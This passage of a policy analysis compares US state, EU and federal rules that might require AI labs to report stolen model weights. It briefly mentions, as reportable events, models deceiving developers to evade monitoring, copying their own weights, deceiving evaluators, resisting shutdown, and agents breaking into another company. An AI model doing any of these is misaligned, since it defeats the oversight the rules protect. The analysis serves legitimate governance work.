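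A separate duty on developers would suit the problem better, and some laws outside CIRCIA already impose one. It would need a limit that CIRCIA doesn't provide, because a lab that had to report every break-in involving its models would have to investigate what criminals did with its chatbots worldwide. A duty covering only agents the lab itself was running would be far easier to comply with, and would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents.

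Australia is considering reporting requirements for AI incidents. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes the plan as mandatory reporting. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends only that officials consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and incidents involving agents, and it sets no rule or start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and it hopes to legislate in 2027.

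## Other laws that would require AI labs to report

Suppose again that a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a lab's best model, and nobody is hurt. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would not require the lab to report the theft, because all three cover stolen weights only if the theft causes death or injury. A lab that has signed the EU's code of practice would have to report it to the EU within five days. In the United States, the lab might have to report it under stock market rules or a defence contract, depending on who owns the lab and which servers held the weights. Two bills in Congress would cover the theft directly, but neither has become law.

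| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force? | Does this theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft that causes death or injury; three other kinds of incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 | No |
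| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | From 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach | European AI Office | Yes | Yes, for labs that signed the code |
| US securities rules | A cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a filing | Yes, for listed companies | Probably, if the model is important to the business |
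| Defence contract clause | A cyber incident affecting sensitive defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense | Yes, for contractors that have accepted it | Only if the theft touches such information or systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or removal | 72 hours from reasonable belief | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | No | Yes |
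| AI Incident Reporting Act | Theft of weights, or a credible attempt | 7 days from reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce | No | Yes, if Commerce has designated the model |

### Three states that wait for an injury

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis has the same wording. Legislators added this condition in late amendments, according to the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

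A theft by human hackers does not fit the other three kinds of incident either. One is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in lost property, including intangible property. A leading model's weights may well be worth that much, but the loss must result from something a model does, such as evading its developer's control.

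The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is reportable even if no one is injured. A developer might therefore have to tell California if a model used deception to copy its own weights out of the lab, even though it would not have to report a spy stealing the same weights if no one was hurt.

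Under SB 53, a theft by spies could become reportable later. If the thief used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died, the lab would have 15 days to report after discovering that the theft had led to the death. It might never discover this, because it cannot see what the thief does with the copy. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so the theft alone would not trigger it.

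Under the injury condition, labs don't have to report minor security lapses to a state emergency office, which could do little about foreign espionage anyway. But the condition also means that California would learn of a stolen model only after the theft had led to harm, which an earlier report might have helped prevent.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold does not depend on revenue, so a small, well-funded lab that CIRCIA might miss could still have a duty to report in California. The fines apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, according to the penalty provision quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A smaller developer has the same duty to report but does not face that fine for failing to do so.

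Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A large developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights would therefore have to report a theft even if it injured no one.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have been stricter than California's SB 53. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it listed unauthorised access to weights as an example of a safety incident and did not require an injury. The event only had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned some key definitions with California's. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible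 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition as SB 53. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, but a lab does not have to report stolen weights if no one is injured.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same condition and also gives developers 72 hours to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent safety auditors from 2028. An auditor might learn of a theft while checking whether the lab had followed its own framework, but this could be many months after the theft.

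### Europe's five-day deadline

Only the EU has AI rules in force that clearly cover the theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply.

According to Kodama and Chen, the code gives a company two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They list "model weight exfiltration" as an example of a serious breach and mention no requirement that it cause injury.

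After the five-day report, the lab must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must analyse the root cause and describe what the lab has done about it. As under CIRCIA, it is unclear when an incident counts as resolved if the thief still has the model.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. A developer that has not signed must still comply with the AI Act by other adequate means, but it could argue that this theft is not a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not mention stolen data. The European Commission would probably answer that the code shows what compliance requires, but a court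 might disagree.

It is also uncertain whether the rules cover unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But signatories to the code commit to securing models during development, and possibly to stricter security as a model nears completion. A lab that lost an unreleased model could argue that it need not report the loss, but a signatory would take a risk by relying on that argument.

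The EU's rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, an American lab could therefore be required to report a stolen model to the EU but not to the US federal government.

### Duties to investors and government customers

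#### Securities disclosure

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to report material cyber incidents within four business days, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes in a comparison of deadlines. The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, mostly those with listed shares. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision.

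The theft of a model would almost certainly be material for a standalone lab, since its models are most of what it sells. But a standalone lab has this reporting duty only once it becomes a reporting company, usually by listing its shares. Google's parent, Alphabet, already has the duty. Because it earns most of its money from advertising, it could argue more plausibly that losing one model would not matter much to investors, though that argument would be hard to make if the model were its newest Gemini.

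Unlike a CIRCIA report, the filing is public and is meant to tell investors what happened and how it may affect the business. The company can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response, but another lab would need those details to check its own systems. The Attorney General can let a company delay the filing if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, as it could after the theft of a model that is good at hacking.

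#### Defence and other federal contracts

The Pentagon's standard cyber clause, long numbered 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovery. It defines incidents broadly, including potential harm to a system or the information on it. But contractors only have to report an incident under the clause if it affects covered defence information, a system that holds it, or operationally critical support.

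The clause would usually require a lab to report stolen weights if it trained the model on controlled military documents, because the weights then arguably contain defence information, or if it kept such documents on the system the intruders entered. If the lab does its defence work on separate servers and the intruders took a commercial model from the research network, the clause does not require a report, even if the model would be useful to a foreign army.

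Civilian federal contracts may also require labs to report incidents. In October 2023 the agencies that write federal procurement rules proposed that technology contractors report security incidents to CISA within eight hours. The proposal would cover incidents on systems used to develop a product sold to the government, which could easily include the servers that hold a chatbot's weights. It carried out part of a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, and under section 681b(g) of the U.S. Code, CIRCIA's reporting provisions do not affect the government's power to implement that order. A lab with federal customers could therefore face a contract deadline much shorter than CIRCIA's.

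### When another report can replace the CIRCIA report

A lab that CIRCIA covered would have to report the theft to CISA even if it had already told California, New York or Brussels. Congress did create an exception for companies that report substantially similar information elsewhere, but section 681b(a)(5)(B) sets several conditions:

- A law, regulation or contract requires the company to make the other report.
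- The other report goes to a federal agency.
- It contains substantially similar information and is due within a substantially similar time.
- CISA and that agency have an agreement and a working way to share reports.

Reports to state and foreign governments do not meet the second condition, and CISA cannot waive that condition in the final rule. A phone call to the FBI does not meet the first condition because it is voluntary.

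An SEC filing goes to a federal agency, but it has much less detail than a CIRCIA report, and the company may file it later. In its 2024 proposal, CISA planned to check whether the information required in the two reports was functionally equivalent. An SEC filing that leaves out how the intruders got in would not meet that standard.

The defence clause is the most promising candidate for the exception because it has the same 72-hour limit and also asks for technical information. But it would help a lab only when the theft affects defence information. A lab has no duty to report an ordinary theft from research servers to the Pentagon, so the exception does not apply.

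Congress required agencies' agreements with CISA to ensure that reports reach CISA by CIRCIA's own deadlines. If a lab used all 72 hours before reporting to the Pentagon, the Pentagon would have to pass the report on almost at once. A company can skip sending updates to CISA only if the updates it sends the other agency meet the same conditions as the original report.

A lab cannot arrange this itself, because it depends on two agencies signing an agreement. The lab should be able to find out whether they have signed one, because Congress told the agencies to publish these agreements wherever practicable.

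The states have their own exceptions for federal reports, but CIRCIA doesn't fit them well. California may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk", according to the codified text published by Counsel Stack. Congress, however, wrote CIRCIA to deal with hacking in general. New York has a similar test and would still require a copy of the federal report. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits, as Morrison Foerster points out, and CIRCIA has none.

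### Two bills in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill to create a federal regulator for frontier AI. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. The period would start when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, much as under CIRCIA.

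The bill uses California's list of four incidents but removes the injury condition from two of them. A lab would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorised alteration or removal of them, or loss of control of the model, even if no one was injured. The bill defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so a lab would have to report the theft of even one file out of hundreds, without waiting to find out whether the thief had a complete copy.

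The reporting duty would apply to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its revenue or AI spending. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and be listed on a federal register. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

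The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if labs learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

A developer that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, whereas CIRCIA sets no fine. Developers would also get less protection than under CIRCIA, because the reporting section requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to reports but does not bar officials from using a report against the company that sent it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the section. A lab's lawyers would probably write a much more guarded report for Commerce than for CISA.

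The required contents would also be limited to the date, an explanation of why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Unless those regulations required roughly the information CISA wants, a report to Commerce would not be substantially similar to a CIRCIA report, and a lab covered by both laws would have to report twice. CISA would probably see both reports, because CIRCIA will require federal agencies to forward any cyber incident report they receive.

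The bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident reporting duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws whose reporting duties would be blocked. This would increase coverage of stolen weights, since the federal duty is broader than the state duties it would replace. But states could not pass a stronger reporting rule later.

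LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of early September 2026. The House also referred it to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It deals almost entirely with reporting and would not require audits or public safety frameworks.

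The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, with particular weight given to what a model can do. It sets no computing threshold, so it could cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. It could also cover a company that heavily modified someone else's model. Until the Secretary decides, nobody can say for certain which labs the bill would cover.

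A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary could set a shorter period, and would have to for events that posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

This rule covers weights more broadly than any other compared here. It covers theft, unauthorised access, and attempts that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect" of success, whereas CIRCIA cannot cover attempts that jeopardise nothing. It also covers cases where a model outside a testing environment seems to be trying to copy its own weights out of the lab without permission.

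Moran's bill would also require developers to report a model that deceived its evaluators or resisted being shut down, a model that had acquired abilities that could seriously help people attack infrastructure or make weapons, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. These are not security incidents in the ordinary sense. They may involve no theft and no damaged system, in which case CIRCIA would not cover them.

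The penalties of up to $2 million a day are heavier than the FRONTIER Act's, but the protections are closer to CIRCIA's. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate that developer, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger, and could use independently obtained evidence to hold the developer liable for the underlying event.

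A report under this bill would almost certainly not replace a CIRCIA report, because the bill's limit is seven days. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a covered lab that lost its weights would have to report to CISA within three days and to Commerce within seven.

The table compares the two bills with CIRCIA for a lab and a model that all three cover.

| Event | CIRCIA, under the 2024 proposal | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
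|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a whole frontier model | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Hackers copy 2% of the weight files before the lab stops them | Arguable | Reportable | Probably reportable, at least as an attempted theft |
| Hackers come close to the weights but never reach them | Depends on what else they accessed | Not reportable | Reportable if they had a credible chance |
| An employee takes training methods but no weights | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable unless Commerce adds it by rule |
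| The lab's agent breaks into another company | Not reportable by the lab | Probably reportable, as a loss of control | Probably reportable |

The fourth row shows a serious gap in both bills. Neither would have required Google to report Linwei Ding's theft, because the charges against him did not involve model weights.

### Which channel suits AI labs

The case for using CIRCIA is that stealing a model is mostly like any other hack, except for what is taken. CISA will receive reports from many industries, so it could notice that the same group had attacked a lab and a power company in the same month, while an office that receives reports only from AI developers could not. CIRCIA is also already law, and the 2024 proposal would cover large labs without any special provision.

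Supporters of a separate law start from the events that CIRCIA does not cover. Rep. Jay Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would require "timely reporting of serious safety incidents" from the most advanced developers, and his office argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The best reason for a separate channel is that judging these reports takes knowledge of AI more than of network security. For example, an official who reads that a model has evaded its developer's monitoring needs to know how serious that is. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests AI models.

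In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblowers matter when model weights are stolen because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a lab has kept the theft quiet.

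The argument for relying on voluntary sharing is that engineers at one lab can warn engineers at another within hours, without waiting for lawyers to approve a formal report, and may be franker when nothing they write can lead to a penalty. Some evidence supports this. Labs already work together against distillation, and OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in within about a day of finding out.

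The same company was far slower to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Voluntary sharing works least well when the news is embarrassing and nobody else knows it, as is true of many thefts of model weights. California's legislators reached a similar view of safety reporting in general, finding in SB 53 that leading developers had voluntarily adopted good practices but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

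#### Whether CISA could use the reports

The main practical objection to CIRCIA is that CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, or about 26,000 a year if reporting had begun in 2026. A handful of labs would add very few reports, but a report of a stolen model could go unread among thousands about ransomware.

CISA has acted quickly on good information. In 2023 it sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations that had ransomware intruders in their networks but had not yet lost their data, relying heavily on tips from security researchers and companies. That record suggests CISA could make good use of reports about how intruders got in, but it is little evidence of whether CISA could judge the danger of a stolen model. It also predates the staff cuts.

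Commerce, by contrast, would receive few reports, but the under secretary post responsible for reading them does not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary charge large developers fees to cover the cost of keeping the register, but not the cost of analysing incidents. Unless Congress funded that analysis separately, Commerce would have too few staff to act on the reports.

CISA and Commerce could divide the work without a new law. If CISA's reporting form asked about model weights, CISA could pass the relevant reports to Commerce's AI specialists under its existing duty to share reports with other agencies. Commerce would then get early notice of weights stolen from any covered lab, but not of failed thefts or of AI agents that attack someone else.
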